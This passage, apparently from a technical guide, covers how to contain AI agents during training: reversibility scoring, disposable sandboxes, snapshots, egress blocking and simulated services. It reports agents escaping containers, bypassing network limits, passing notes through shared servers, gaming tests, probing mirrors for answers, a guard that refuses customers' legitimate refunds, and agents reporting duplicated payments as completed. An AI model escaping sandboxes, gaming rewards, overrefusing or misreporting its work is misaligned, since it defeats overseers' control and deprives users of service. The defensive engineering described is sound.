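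*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) scores how reversible an action is from 0 to 1 instead of sorting actions into classes. For each tool that changes something, a person records which other tool could reverse it, how confident they are in that, and how much the reversal would lose. Before the agent acts, the program looks for a sequence of steps that would undo the action. A step that restores the state exactly scores its confidence weight w, and one that only compensates scores w × (1 − loss). With a weight of 0.9, for example, a reversal that loses 10% scores 0.81.

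The sequence as a whole gets the score of its weakest step:

φ(sequence) = min φ(step)

Three steps with scores of 1, 0.99 and 0 together score 0, whereas an average would give a misleading 0.66. POLAR refuses any action that scores below 0.80 or has no complete reversal.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on a benchmark of simulated customer service covering airline, retail and telecom tasks. Average reward improved in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and task type. Four of the six models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on airline tasks. In retail, the larger models lost heavily, with gpt-oss-120B falling from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR's most frequent refusals for that model included 150 attempts to process a return and 103 to process an exchange. The score counted these as outside effects, although customers may have been entitled to ask for them.

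It is also unclear how much the search for a reversal contributed to the gains. In a separate test on airline tasks, Kang and colleagues removed almost all the reversals available to the program, so it refused nearly every change. Reward rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full program. The benefit may have come mostly from stopping weak agents from making changes. Reward also does not measure how much harm the refusals prevented.

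On the refund desk, such a rule would block the work the agent is there to learn, since a valid refund is as hard to reverse as an invalid one. In deployment, a company may have to choose between allowing the refund and blocking it. During training, a low score is instead a reason to change the environment so that the agent can keep practising the task without real money.

### Used-up resources and disclosure

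POLAR distinguishes two kinds of action that a backup cannot cover, and it gives both a score of zero. They are actions that use up something the system cannot replenish, such as a single-use certificate, and actions that affect something outside the system, such as sending an e-mail. The distinction is useful for training because the two kinds call for different entries on the list.

For used-up resources, the entry should be an amount, such as the hours of computing that an agent like ROME's could divert to mining. A monthly e-mail allowance refills, but the invoices the shop couldn't send are still late. Money is harder to classify because it can sometimes be recovered. The five Reversibility Classes have no separate class for consumption, and a developer could reasonably call lost computing time R2 if buying more is an acceptable substitute. Under any class, the useful figure is the most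 that one episode could use, multiplied by the number of episodes.

For disclosure, the entry should state what information could leave and who would receive it. According to Doan's *Another OpenAI sandbox fails, agentic AI system gains internet access*, the agent that reached an outside chatbot in September sent at least 20 queries, including one asking for the capital of France. OpenAI cannot recall that question, just as it could not recall a leaked password. Both would be classed as irreversible, so the list has to record severity separately.

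Information can also leave through tools that seem only to read. When an agent fetches a web page, the address it requests can carry data to whoever runs the site. Waghmare and Sufi therefore raise a tool to R4 if it can send data out and the agent has already read data in the same session, unless every destination is on an approved list. They replayed recorded runs in which attackers had planted instructions for the agent. Their rule flagged the harmful action in all 29 runs where they could identify one, while a simpler rule based on reading and writing flagged it in 18. The entire difference came from treating web page fetches as a possible way to send data out.

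### The refund desk, classified

The classes below are judgments about a live desk with real customers. They would change with the payment company's terms or the agent's permissions.

| Action | Who else reads or relies on the result | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a ticket | Nobody | R0 | Nothing changes, but the agent now holds customer data |
| Add a note to a ticket | Staff | R1 | The database keeps the earlier text, and the agent may restore it until someone acts on the note |
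| Close a ticket | Staff and the customer | R2 | The agent can reopen it, but the customer has waited longer |
| Delete a ticket | Staff | R1 with a saved copy, R4 without | The copy must include everything, and later changes must survive |
| Order a refund that the shop can still cancel | Payment company | R2 | Cancellation has a known cost |
| Pay out a refund | Customer, bank and accounts department | R3 | The customer has to agree to send the money back |
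| Send an e-mail | Customer | R4 | The customer may have read it |
| Use up the e-mail allowance | Everyone who sends the shop's invoices | Used up | No saved copy contains the lost allowance |

The financial profiles mentioned earlier grade some of these differently. They treat any executed payment as irreversible, and closing a case as only partly reversible. The disagreement over payments matters little to the designer, because a reset cannot undo R3 or R4 actions.

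An action's class also doesn't depend on whether the agent is cheating. An agent that checks a claim properly, pays a valid refund and tells the customer has taken an R4 action, and so has an agent that refunds everyone.

### Why rare events matter in a long run

A designer may decide that some lasting side effect is too unlikely to worry about. Whether that is reasonable depends on the length of the run. If each episode has a probability p of causing one, and episodes are independent, the chance of at least one in n episodes is:

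P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−np)

If an event happens in one per million episodes, a run of a million episodes has a 63% chance of at least one such event. The chance is about 10% for a run of 100,000 episodes and 95% for a run of three million. To keep it below 1% over a million episodes, the rate has to be about one in 100 million or lower.

Claude Mythos Preview got around network restrictions about 100 times per million training episodes, though some of those successes may have left no lasting effect. Irreversible actions are more common in ordinary work. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), about 0.8% of 998,481 sampled tool calls by its customers' agents, or roughly 8,000, appeared irreversible. Claude assigned those labels, some of the calls may have been simulations, and the figure covers deployment, where the actions were mostly part of the job. It suggests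 how often an agent might take irreversible actions in training if it practised the same work on live systems.

Real episodes aren't independent either. An exploit that earns reward becomes more common as training continues, and changes left behind by one agent can help the next. At the same average rate of side effects, this clustering makes a run with none somewhat more likely, but a run that has one is likely to have many. For example, the 200 bad episodes on the refund desk all came from one learned habit.

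Testing alone can't establish that the rate of side effects is low enough. If the true rate were one per million episodes, a test of a million episodes would still have no side effects 37% of the time. Ruling out that rate with 95% confidence takes about three million episodes without a side effect, and ruling out one in 100 million takes about 300 million.

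## Making the environment resettable between episodes

Since testing can't show that lasting side effects are rare enough, it is safer to let the agent change things and then discard the changes. Discarding changes is also easier than undoing them, because the developer only has to know where the agent could write, not everything it did. Training systems therefore give each episode its own copy of the environment and delete the copy afterwards.

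### How a disposable environment works

The environment starts from a base image, a read-only set of files that holds the operating system, the programs and the task's data. For the refund desk, the image might contain the ticket software, the shop's rules and a ticket database with invented customers. Thousands of episodes can use the same image at once because none of them can change it.

The software then puts an empty writable layer on top of the image for each episode. When the agent opens a file, the filesystem looks in the writable layer first and then in the image. When the agent edits a file, the filesystem copies it into the writable layer and changes only the copy, a method known as copy-on-write. When the agent deletes a file, the filesystem leaves a marker in the writable layer that hides the original. The agent sees an ordinary disk with the file gone, but the image is unchanged.

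Sharing the image saves a lot of space. If it takes up B gigabytes and episode i changes dᵢ gigabytes, n episodes need:

B + d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

A thousand episodes that each change 50 MB of a 6 GB image need 56 GB of storage if they share the image and save only their changes, compared with about 6,000 GB if each episode has a full copy.

A container or virtual machine holds these files and limits which processes, files and network addresses the agent can reach. When the episode ends, the software copies out the log and the agent's answer, stops every process and deletes the writable layer. The next episode starts with a new, empty layer over the same image. These steps are the same whatever the agent did, so they also remove changes made by an exploit that nobody noticed.

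*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang et al., 2026) describes how the Chinese AI company DeepSeek does this at scale. DeepSeek splits the read-only part into a base system, a workspace for the task and a set of tools, so it can update one tool without rebuilding the image of every task that uses it. In one week, its containers used 11,266 base images and 102,171 workspaces. One unit of the system, with about 160 machines, starts around three million sandboxes a day.

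The answer that the software copies out of the sandbox needs its own check because nothing else in the sandbox survives. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's service for training coding agents, which extracts only a patch (a list of code changes) and applies it in a separate sandbox for grading. The patch leaves out test configuration files because an earlier agent had used one to bypass the tests.

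### Resetting a database

A small database can sit inside the sandbox, where the writable layer records every change to it. However, a standard layered filesystem may copy a whole file when the agent edits a small part of it, as Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) note in *DeltaBox*. Changing one row of a 2 GB database file could therefore copy all 2 GB. Filesystems that copy only the changed blocks avoid this.

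For a database on a separate server, the designer can give each episode its own clone, often called a branch. *BranchBench* (2026) defines a branch as a named, isolated copy that can change independently while sharing as much unchanged data as possible with its parent. Several products offer branches, but they may not keep up with training. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) reports that Neon, Xata, Tiger, Dolt and PostgreSQL all failed to complete a benchmark, even at a modest size, in which agents repeatedly branch a database, change it and evaluate the result. A reset needs only one branch per episode, which is a lighter load, so a designer should test the products under that load before ruling them out.

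An open transaction uses even fewer resources. The software starts a transaction before the episode, runs the agent's database commands inside it and aborts it at the end, and the database then removes the changes, as Gray described. This fails if the agent can write its own database commands, since it could commit the transaction. A grader that connects separately won't see the uncommitted changes, and the transaction may block other episodes from using the same records until it ends. Some traces also remain after the abort. PostgreSQL, for example, doesn't take back row numbers it has already issued. The method suits short tasks in which a tool controls the connection and the agent can only fill in values.

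### Deleting a sandbox instead of cleaning it

Cleaning a used sandbox for the next episode can be faster than starting a new one. For coding tasks, the obvious cleaning commands are git reset and git clean, which return a code repository to a saved version and delete files that the repository doesn't track. Yan and colleagues warn that these commands don't restore the whole environment.

Amazon therefore reuses only grading sandboxes, and reuse is optional. The software first records the state of things that past graders had changed, including installed packages, home directories, the time zone and running processes. After each use it restores them all or deletes the sandbox. It never reuses a sandbox more than eight times, and it retires one whose verdict contradicts an earlier grading. However, it checks only what it recorded. That gap is acceptable for a grader running known tests, but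 an agent trained to search its surroundings for an advantage may find something the software didn't record.

Deletion can also fail without anyone noticing. If a training program requests a sandbox and then stops waiting for it, the sandbox may start anyway, with nobody using it or due to delete it. In one of Amazon's stress tests, 5,904 sandboxes remained until the final cleanup, and at the peak, running sandboxes outnumbered agents by at least 4,181. Amazon's software now finishes each request even after the caller has left, then keeps or deletes the resulting sandbox. DeepSeek also gives each sandbox a time limit, after which the system reclaims it. The limit saves money and helps protect state outside the sandbox, because a forgotten sandbox may contain a process that is still running.

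A related mistake is to send a command again after it times out. Yan and colleagues send each command once, because a timed-out command may have partly run. On the refund desk, a retry could pay the same customer twice.

### Containers and virtual machines

A container uses the host machine's kernel, the core program that controls memory, files and devices. A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware, so a fault in that kernel usually stays inside the virtual machine. A microVM is a virtual machine cut down to start quickly and use little memory.

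Containers cost less than microVMs. DeepSeek has run at least 3,200 containers on one machine, compared with 800 microVMs. But containers on the same machine share a kernel, so damage to it affects them all. At DeepSeek, an agent searching every file on its system for text reached a special kernel file, triggered a bug and crashed the kernel. Another agent tried to get around file restrictions by swapping the stored contents of two files, which corrupted the filesystem and forced it to shut down. To limit such damage, DeepSeek runs its containers inside larger virtual machines.

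gVisor is a middle option that handles most of a sandbox's requests in a separate program before they reach the host's kernel. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using it for every task at first. A growing number of the more complicated tasks ran into missing Linux features and subtle bugs, so the team moved those tasks to microVMs. Such differences also affect scores, since a correct answer can fail on a system that doesn't behave like ordinary Linux.

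Amazon kept using ordinary containers because, on its cloud, microVMs need either whole physical machines or virtual machines that can run others inside them, and gVisor only partly supports the network filter that Amazon's sandboxes use. Yan and colleagues therefore don't claim protection against a malicious program on the same machine. In *BunshinRL*, Huang, Srivatsa and colleagues (2026) consider containers sufficient for web and desktop tasks that need no special privileges.

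The case for a virtual machine is stronger for agents that can find new security flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent at OpenAI escaped from its container into the surrounding virtual machine in July 2026. Network controls blocked the agent's direct route to the internet, and it went through the shared package server instead. The virtual machine's network and every service it can reach therefore need protection too.

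### What a snapshot saves and how long it takes

Some starting states take a long time to prepare because the software may have to install packages, load a large code index or sign in to an application. A snapshot saves the prepared state so that each episode can start from it. Snapshot methods differ in whether they save files, running processes or both. The table gives the times that Dong and colleagues list. They measured the last three rows on their own coding workload, and the other rows are typical ranges.

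| Method | What it saves | Time to save | Time to restore | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git worktree | Files under version control | 0.1–1 s | 0.1–1 s | Loses processes |
| Copying a directory | Files | 0.1–10 s | 0.1–10 s | Time grows with the directory |
| Saving a container as an image and restarting it | Files | 0.05–10 s | 1–10 s | Restarts every process |
| Filesystem snapshot (Btrfs or LVM) | Files | 0.01–0.1 s | 0.01–1 s | Loses processes |
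| Firecracker microVM snapshot | Memory and processes | 0.2–2 s | 0.12–0.7 s | Needs a matching copy of the disk |
| CubeSandbox | Files and processes | 0.84 s | 0.64 s | Saves the whole machine's memory |
| E2B | Files and processes | 1.07 s | 0.42 s | Pauses the machine while saving |
| DeltaBox | Files and processes | 0.011 s | 0.002 s | Modified filesystem software in the kernel |

DeltaBox is faster because it saves only what changed since the last snapshot. In the workload that Dong and colleagues studied, each agent step changed on average 12.2% of process memory and about 0.005% of the files. To save the files, DeltaBox freezes the current writable layer and puts a new one on top. It also keeps a frozen copy of the processes in memory and starts new ones from that copy, which takes about 2 milliseconds, or 9 if it has to fall back on a copy from disk. DeltaBox saves while the language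 model is producing its next action, so the agent doesn't have to wait.

Restore speed matters little when training resets the environment once per episode. E2B's restore takes about 0.1% of the median episode that Zhou and colleagues measured. Speed matters more when training branches from the middle of an episode or starts many copies of one state at once. DeltaBox can start up to 64 episodes from one prepared state at 0.55 to 5.1 milliseconds each, and the whole operation ran 10.4 to 24.7 times faster than on CubeSandbox and E2B.

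A snapshot of files omits running processes, so some systems restore them by replaying every earlier command. In one setup that Dong and colleagues measured, a restore took 14.2 seconds, about half of it spent on replay. Replay is dangerous if a command acted on an outside system, because that system will receive the command again. For this reason, DeepSeek's older method for recovering interrupted training jobs reused the recorded results of finished commands instead of running them again.

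A memory snapshot also copies logins and open connections, which creates a different hazard. Dong and colleagues keep network connections outside the process they copy, because restoring a snapshot doesn't reset the far end of a connection. If the designer saves an environment after the agent has logged in to a service and starts 100 episodes from it, all 100 use the same login, so it is better to issue logins after the restore.

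A snapshot preserves any tampering that happened before it was saved. DeepSeek lets AI agents build training environments and saves the result as an incremental disk snapshot. Before saving, it removes leftover data so that reference answers don't end up in the image, and it uses separate accounts for the agents that build environments and those that train in them. *Let It Flow* reports that Alibaba's sandbox manager can also save a running sandbox as a new image. If someone did this after an exploit, each later reset would restore the exploit's effects. Designers should save images only from runs that no agent in training has touched, and record who made each one.

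### A transactional sandbox for coding agents

*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Boyang Yan, 2025) applies Gray's idea of a transaction to single commands instead of whole episodes. A filter first sorts each command into one of three groups. Read-only commands, such as listing files, run immediately. Commands on a list of destructive ones, such as deleting the whole disk, never run. For anything else that might change files, such as installing a package, the sandbox copies the project directory and then runs the command. If the command reports an error, the sandbox restores the copy. Otherwise it keeps the change and discards the copy.

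Yan tested it with a small language model of about 26 million parameters and a project directory of about 250 MB. In 20 attempts of each kind, every read-only command ran, the filter blocked every listed destructive command, and the sandbox reversed every failed change and kept every valid one. Twenty attempts is a small sample, since a sandbox that failed 14% of the time would still pass 20 tests in a row about one time in 20.

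The sandbox increased the time to install a package from 4.69 seconds to 6.51 seconds, and most of the extra 1.82 seconds went on copying the directory. Yan reports this as a 14.5% overhead, but 1.82 seconds is about 39% of 4.69. The 1.82 seconds is more useful for planning. An episode with 50 such commands would take about a minute and a half longer. Filesystem snapshots could reduce this delay, and the filesystem on Yan's test machine already supported them.

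A sandbox that restores its state only when a command fails can miss reward exploits, which usually consist of commands that succeed. If an agent deletes a failing test file, for example, the command returns no error and the sandbox keeps the deletion. Training therefore needs a restore at the end of every episode, whether or not there were errors. Restoring after each command can only supplement this.

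Yan also concedes that the method covers only the local disk. If an agent rents a cloud server and a later check fails, the sandbox has to tell the cloud company to shut the server down. Yan concludes that such a sandbox would need to know the inverse of every outside call it allows. Many calls, such as the refund desk's payments and emails, have no inverse.

The same limit applies to newer and faster systems. BunshinRL (Huang et al.) saves time by predicting the agent's next tool call and running it in a copy of the workspace while the model is still thinking. If the prediction is wrong, the system discards the copy. Together with other shortcuts, this cut the time to run episodes by 23%. The copy covers only the local workspace, so designers should never allow this for tools that reach real services, where a wrong prediction could make the shop pay a refund that the agent never chose to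 issue.

### What it costs to start thousands of sandboxes

Training jobs request sandboxes in bursts, with DeepSeek's largest jobs requesting up to 32,000 at a time. In a burst of 10,000 requests at Amazon, half the sandboxes were delivered within 116 seconds and all of them within 308 seconds.

Much of the delay comes from moving container images to the machines. DeepSeek found that programs read only 4% to 13% of the data in its sampled images, so it loads each part when a program first reads it. In a test with 8,192 containers, all tasks finished in about 35 minutes, compared with over an hour when each machine downloaded whole images first.

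Sandboxes also take up memory, and 256 episodes at 4 GB per sandbox need 1 TB. BunshinRL shares memory between sandboxes and copies a page only when one of them changes it. This cut peak memory by 30% on one benchmark and 43% on another, each compared with a different existing system. These overheads don't justify reusing a sandbox after an agent has used it, because starting faster from a clean image saves much of the same time.

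### How a shared service carries changes between episodes

Even a perfect reset of the sandbox does not reset the systems it connects to. OpenAI's agents could build their message board because many episodes shared one package server and a login that allowed uploads. Deleting an agent's sandbox left its notes on the server for the next agent to find.

The designer can break this link between episodes by preventing agents from writing to the service, or by giving each episode its own copy and deleting that copy with the sandbox.

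Writes are hard to prevent because a request to read can also change a service. A cache keeps copies of what people have asked for, so each new request may add something to it. In a hypothetical example that OpenAI modelled on behaviour it saw in training, an agent puts a message into a web address, and a shared page that lists requested addresses shows it to other agents, without anyone uploading anything. To close such a channel, the designer has to hide the list and stop the cache from storing new items during the run.

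Sharing one login across episodes makes these problems worse. The service records every episode as the same user, so the designer can't cut off one agent without cutting off all of them. If one agent finds a way to gain extra rights with that login, every other agent can try the same thing.

Episodes that share hardware can also affect each other. DeepSeek puts many sandboxes on each processor because about 90% of them use no more than 5% of the processing power they request. In its tests, other work on the same processor slowed time-sensitive tasks by 45.2%, and better scheduling cut the slowdown to 17.3%. A game-playing agent with a fixed time limit per move could score badly because other sandboxes slowed it down.

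### Read-only mirrors and separate logins

A read-only mirror is a server that holds a fixed set of packages and accepts no uploads. A process outside the training run fills it in advance. The mirror should have no route to the internet, because an agent could otherwise reach the internet by making the mirror fetch pages.

Programs should request each image by its digest, a fingerprint computed from its contents, because a name such as "latest" can point to different contents over time. If the contents are altered, they no longer match the digest. Amazon used digests in all its training runs so that the agent's sandbox and the grader's were identical.

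Even a read-only mirror can leak answers. DeepSeek's agents scanned for reachable mirrors, fetched public code through a server for the Go programming language, and installed newer package releases that might already contain the feature they had to write. Reading this code changes nothing outside the sandbox, but the reward no longer measures whether the agent can do the task. The mirror should hold only the versions a task needs and, for coding tasks, nothing newer than the task itself.

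Some tasks require the model to write to a shared service, for instance to practise publishing a package. Here the designer can give each episode its own login and namespace, which is a section of the service that only that login can see. The software creates both when the episode starts and deletes them when it ends, so the service is reset in the same way as the sandbox. This setup also lets a reviewer trace each action to one episode.

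The sandbox also needs a separate login for incoming connections. In a live check at Amazon, an unrelated program on the cluster ran commands inside sandboxes whose outgoing traffic was blocked. In a grading sandbox, such a program could have changed files and therefore the reward. Amazon now requires a separate access token for each sandbox and accepts connections only from the trainer and the sandbox's host machine.

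### Limits on computing and spending

A reset can't undo some resource use, so the designer has to cap it in advance. Each sandbox needs limits on processor use, memory, disk space, running time and output. Output limits are easy to forget. One DeepSeek agent ran a command that prints the same line forever, and the system recorded tens of gigabytes of output.

Spending on paid services needs a cap for the whole run as well as for each episode, because a limit of $1 per episode still allows $1 million over a million episodes. The rate of spending also needs a limit, so that somebody can react before the run reaches its cap. DeepSeek's system has nested projects in which no subproject can exceed its parent's quota, and a designer could use the same structure for a run and its episodes.

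These limits should be enforced outside the sandbox, at the cloud account or the payment service, where the agent can't change them. Each episode should also have its own allowance, so that one agent can't use up another's.

### Blocking outgoing traffic by default

If outgoing traffic is blocked by default, an agent can reach only the addresses the designer approved. Amazon's software installs the blocking rules before the sandbox starts, and the agent's container can't change them. DeepSeek filters each sandbox's traffic by address, port and protocol, and can change these filters between stages of a task. A sandbox could install its packages first, then lose the network access it used for that before the agent begins.

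A sandbox can be labelled as blocked from the internet when it isn't. In another live check at Amazon, all six sandboxes with that label could reach the internet, because only a modified version of the software installed the blocking rules. The software now applies the label only if it installs the rules.

Restricting network traffic adds little time. Amazon's rules for incoming and outgoing traffic together raised the median time to create a sandbox from 2.2 to 3.7 seconds. The effect on grading is harder to notice. When Yan and colleagues ran the correct solutions to 500 coding tasks under different conditions, blocking outgoing traffic changed the verdict on 11 of them (2.2%). An agent that solved one of those tasks could have received the wrong reward.

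Before training, Amazon checks each task under the same conditions as the training run. The correct solution must pass and an empty answer must fail. The check rejected two tasks that accepted an empty answer. The check takes 0.06 to 0.14 hours of sandbox time per task, or 30 to 70 hours for 500 tasks.

For other kinds of work, the losses depend on what the tasks are meant to teach.

| Restriction | Useful tasks it rules out or makes harder |
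|---|---|
| Read-only mirror | Publishing packages, or using one that nobody added in advance |
| Separate login and namespace | Cooperation between agents, unless the designer gives a team its own shared namespace |
| Limits on computing and spending | Long builds, large test suites and tasks that need costly paid services |
| No outgoing traffic | Web search, live data and work with real online accounts |

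### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI required its research sandboxes to run in microVMs. It removed the package server and blocked all outgoing traffic from the sandboxes, then began allowing traffic to a short list of approved destinations. High-risk workloads can't reach the internet directly or through another service, except that a controlled service supplies cached pages to specific workflows. Separate network controls at the sandbox and the cluster are meant to keep a single failure from opening a way out.

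OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes some of the delay and computing involved. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and on August 18 many workloads for its Astra model were still waiting to move to the new environments. It estimated that its expanded monitoring, which is separate from isolation, used about 20% as much computing as the model activity being monitored. The changes did not prevent the chatbot queries of September 20.

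Anthropic made many of its changes before the July incidents, in a security effort that began in April. It set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, retired shared internal services and required the remaining services to verify each other's identity. After the incidents, it moved its high-risk internal cybersecurity sandboxes to stronger isolation. It also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks, and some were still waiting for review at the end of August. About 150 product engineers moved temporarily to security, reliability and privacy work, which included much more than sandboxes.

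Neither company has published how many tasks it lost to the new restrictions, so Amazon's figure of 11 in 500 is the closest measurement. It covers only coding tasks that mostly run offline anyway, and a set of web tasks would lose far more.

Designers who block network access should recheck every task under the new restrictions, and repair or remove any that agents can't solve without cheating. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings most when the tools or internet access they expected were missing. In the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Anthropic found a similar link in training, where environments that agents can't solve without cheating contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour.

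## Replacing live external services with copies, and training where no copy exists

Blocking outgoing traffic rules out tasks that involve a real online service. Developers can restore many of these tasks by giving the agent a substitute, such as a self-hosted copy of the service, a test account at the provider, a set of recorded responses, or a language model that simulates the service's replies. These substitutes differ in how much of the service's state the developer can hold, inspect and reset.

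Training on a copy keeps the agent's mistakes away from real customers, but it doesn't prevent reward exploits. An agent that learns to refund everyone on a copy of the refund desk will probably do the same on the live one, so the developer still needs regrading and model rollback.

### A copy that the developer runs

A self-hosted copy is a program with the same operations as the real service and its own database of invented records. The training software loads a saved database before each episode, so a reset reverses everything the agent did to the service. AppWorld, which simulates everyday phone apps, and τ-bench, which simulates customer service at an airline and a shop, applied this design to language-model agents in 2024. Both grade an episode by the final state of the simulated world.

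Newer copies also reproduce service failures. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) presents LIMBO, a resettable sandbox of six simulated services, including billing, support tickets and e-mail. One task is to refund a duplicate charge while keeping the original. LIMBO runs on a simulated clock, so a payment can commit 90 seconds after the agent sent the request, when the agent has already been told that the request timed out.

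Simple copies leave such delays out, which can teach an agent a harmful habit. Suppose an agent orders a payment, gets a timeout, finds no record of the payment and orders it again. This is correct on a copy where every payment either goes through immediately or fails. On a real service, the first payment may still be on its way. The agent sees the same timeout and the same empty record in both cases, so any agent that pays again after a failure will also pay twice after a delay, unless it knows how long a delay can last. In Li's tests, leading models created a duplicate in 56% of episodes with a delayed request, although they were instructed to do everything exactly once.

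Agents can avoid duplicates by attaching an idempotency key, a code that makes the service carry out a request only once. When every operation accepted a key, agents used one 98% of the time, and the share of episodes with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. A copy of a payment company's service should accept keys if the company does, so that the agent practises sending them. LIMBO's grader also counts duplicates that the agent later reversed, which is useful in training because agents reported the task as completed in 90% of episodes with duplicates.

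Writing such copies by hand takes time, so researchers have started to automate it. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) gave a coding agent screenshots of real websites and had it rebuild each site with its own program, database and reset script. Each site took 83.5 minutes and cost $3.60 on average. The attempt failed for 39 of 136 websites. Human reviewers found that about 90% of the functions they tried on the rebuilt sites worked, but that the automatic graders judged only 76% of the tasks correctly. The most common cause of grading errors was a reset that did not preserve the random seeds used to fill the database, so the site's contents did not match the data used for grading. Running the grader's setup program again after the reset fixed this.

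Chae and colleagues excluded payments, authentication and personal data from the interface they used to write and check tasks, so their method would leave out most of what matters at a refund desk.

Generated sites can also contain impossible tasks, which most tempt agents to look for workarounds. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) checked 500 generated environments for faults such as broken links and contradictory records. Repairing these raised the share of feasible tasks from 48.6% to 94.8%. Scale is harder to repair. According to *WebForge* (2026), a benchmark of generated websites, its shops have tens to hundreds of products, while a real shop may have millions.

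### A test account at the provider

Many payment companies give developers a test account that accepts invented card numbers and moves no money. An agent that trains with one encounters the provider's own rules and error messages, including any that the author of a copy would have missed.

The provider holds the state, however, so the developer can reset only what the provider lets it delete or recreate. A new test account for each episode is safest, because if all episodes share one account, a refund or a note from one episode will still be there in the next, as with the messages on OpenAI's package server. A provider may also limit requests, and a burst of several thousand episodes could exceed that limit within seconds. Some test accounts can still send real e-mails if the agent enters a real address.

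Using a test account also means letting the agent's requests out of the sandbox. If the provider uses the same web address for test and live requests and tells them apart by the login key, filtering by address can't keep the agent out of the live service. The designer then has to keep every live key out of the agent's reach. This is a demanding requirement, since OpenAI's agents collected access tokens that people had left exposed online.

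### Recorded responses

To make a recording, the developer sends requests to the live service once and saves each request with its response. During training, the software returns the saved response whenever the agent sends a matching request, so no traffic leaves the sandbox. Some systems use recordings to rewind an episode. Li describes one, AgentRewind, that restores the agent's files and working text. It treats calls to outside services as irreversible, so it replays their logged results instead of repeating the calls.

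The agent can't change a recording of a service's responses, so the recording never needs a reset, but it also doesn't reflect the agent's actions. After the agent pays a refund, for example, the recorded balance is still the old one. Recordings therefore work for lookups, such as checking with a courier whether a parcel arrived, but not for anything the agent is supposed to change.

Agents also make requests that nobody recorded. If each request independently has a 95% chance of matching the recording, all 20 requests in an episode will match only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). When a request doesn't match, the software has to return an error, which may give an honest agent a low score, or forward the request to the live service. Some recording tools can forward unmatched requests automatically, so the designer should check that this setting is off before the run.

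Recordings also go out of date. *SynthAgent* (2025), a paper on adapting agents to new websites, explains that data is hard to collect from live sites because they change constantly, often ask visitors to prove they are human, and have security systems that many automated visits may set off. An agent trained on last year's recordings may learn a form or a price that no longer exists.

### A language model that imitates the service

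ToolEmu (2023) used a language model to imitate tools, so that researchers could look for risky behaviour without connecting an agent to real systems. Developers now also train agents with imitated tools. *CM2* (2026), a paper on training agents to use tools, describes a model with 1.5 billion parameters that imitates more than 20,000 tools. In *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026), language models write the tasks, simulate the user, imitate the tools and judge the result.

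*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, Simia. The imitating model receives descriptions of the tools, the expected format of their replies, an example episode and the current episode so far. Each time the agent calls a tool, the model writes a plausible reply. At the end, the model decides whether the agent completed the task and gives a reward of 1 or 0. When an agent asked for the details of a customer the model had no record of, the model invented an address, a date of birth and a stored credit card.

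Such a service is easy to reset because its state exists only in the text of the conversation, which the software deletes. But models often fail to update that state correctly. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading models the current state of a simulated service, a tool call and the code behind the tool, and asked for the tool's reply and the new state. When the call changed nothing, the models got the state right at least 99% of the time. When it changed something, they got the state right in only 10% to 23% of cases, and when it made five or more changes, in only 3% to 12%.

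The test was strict, since one wrong timestamp counts as a failure, and the models answered without extended reasoning. The pattern of errors is still a problem for training. Among the cases with three or more changes where the state was wrong, four of the models had given exactly the right reply 50% to 64% of the time. A single refund could easily involve five changes: the ticket, the payment, the customer's balance, the refund budget and the e-mail allowance. An agent would see "refund paid" and carry on, with no sign that the balance hadn't changed.

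Imitation is also least reliable when an agent does something unusual. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of such simulators, describes how their replies drift from reality as the agent reaches states the simulator never saw in training. Reward exploits often lie in such states. An agent might find that a strangely worded request makes the imitating model report a refund without subtracting any money. If the same model also awards the score, one persuasive message could produce both the false refund and a passing score.

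*LOGIGEN* (2026) reports an agent exploiting a simulated person in this way. The agent trained with a language model playing the customer at two settings of temperature, which controls how much a model's output varies. With the less varied customer, the agent earned higher rewards sooner but then did worse in tests with other models, which suggests that it had learned phrases that worked on one particular simulator. Making the simulated customer more varied reduced the problem.

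### How agents trained on substitutes perform on real services

Good results on another simulation aren't enough to show that training on a substitute works. Training with Simia's imitated tools raised one model's average on the airline and retail tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, from 49.3% to 51.0%. But τ²-bench is itself a simulation, with a language model playing the customer.

Better evidence comes from Mind2Web-Online, a set of tasks on more than 100 real websites. Chae and colleagues used it to test two small models trained on their rebuilt sites, and *InfiniteWeb* (2026) reports a similar test of training on generated websites. Alibaba's Qwen team built a language model to imitate services, trained agents with it, and tested them on real services. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports the results on Tool Decathlon, which has tasks across 32 applications, and WideSearch, which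 asks agents to collect facts from the web.

| Training environment | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt websites, Qwen3-4B (Chae and colleagues) | Mind2Web-Online | 13.18% | 20.45% |
| Rebuilt websites, Llama-3.2-3B (Chae and colleagues) | Mind2Web-Online | 11.36% | 24.55% |
| Generated websites (*InfiniteWeb*) | Mind2Web-Online | 23.0% | 28.7% |
| Imitated tools, no special instructions (*Qwen-AgentWorld*) | Tool Decathlon | 32.4% | 31.5% |
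| Imitated tools with detailed instructions (*Qwen-AgentWorld*) | Tool Decathlon | 32.4% | 36.1% |
| Imitated search engine with invented facts (*Qwen-AgentWorld*) | WideSearch | 34.0% | 50.3% |

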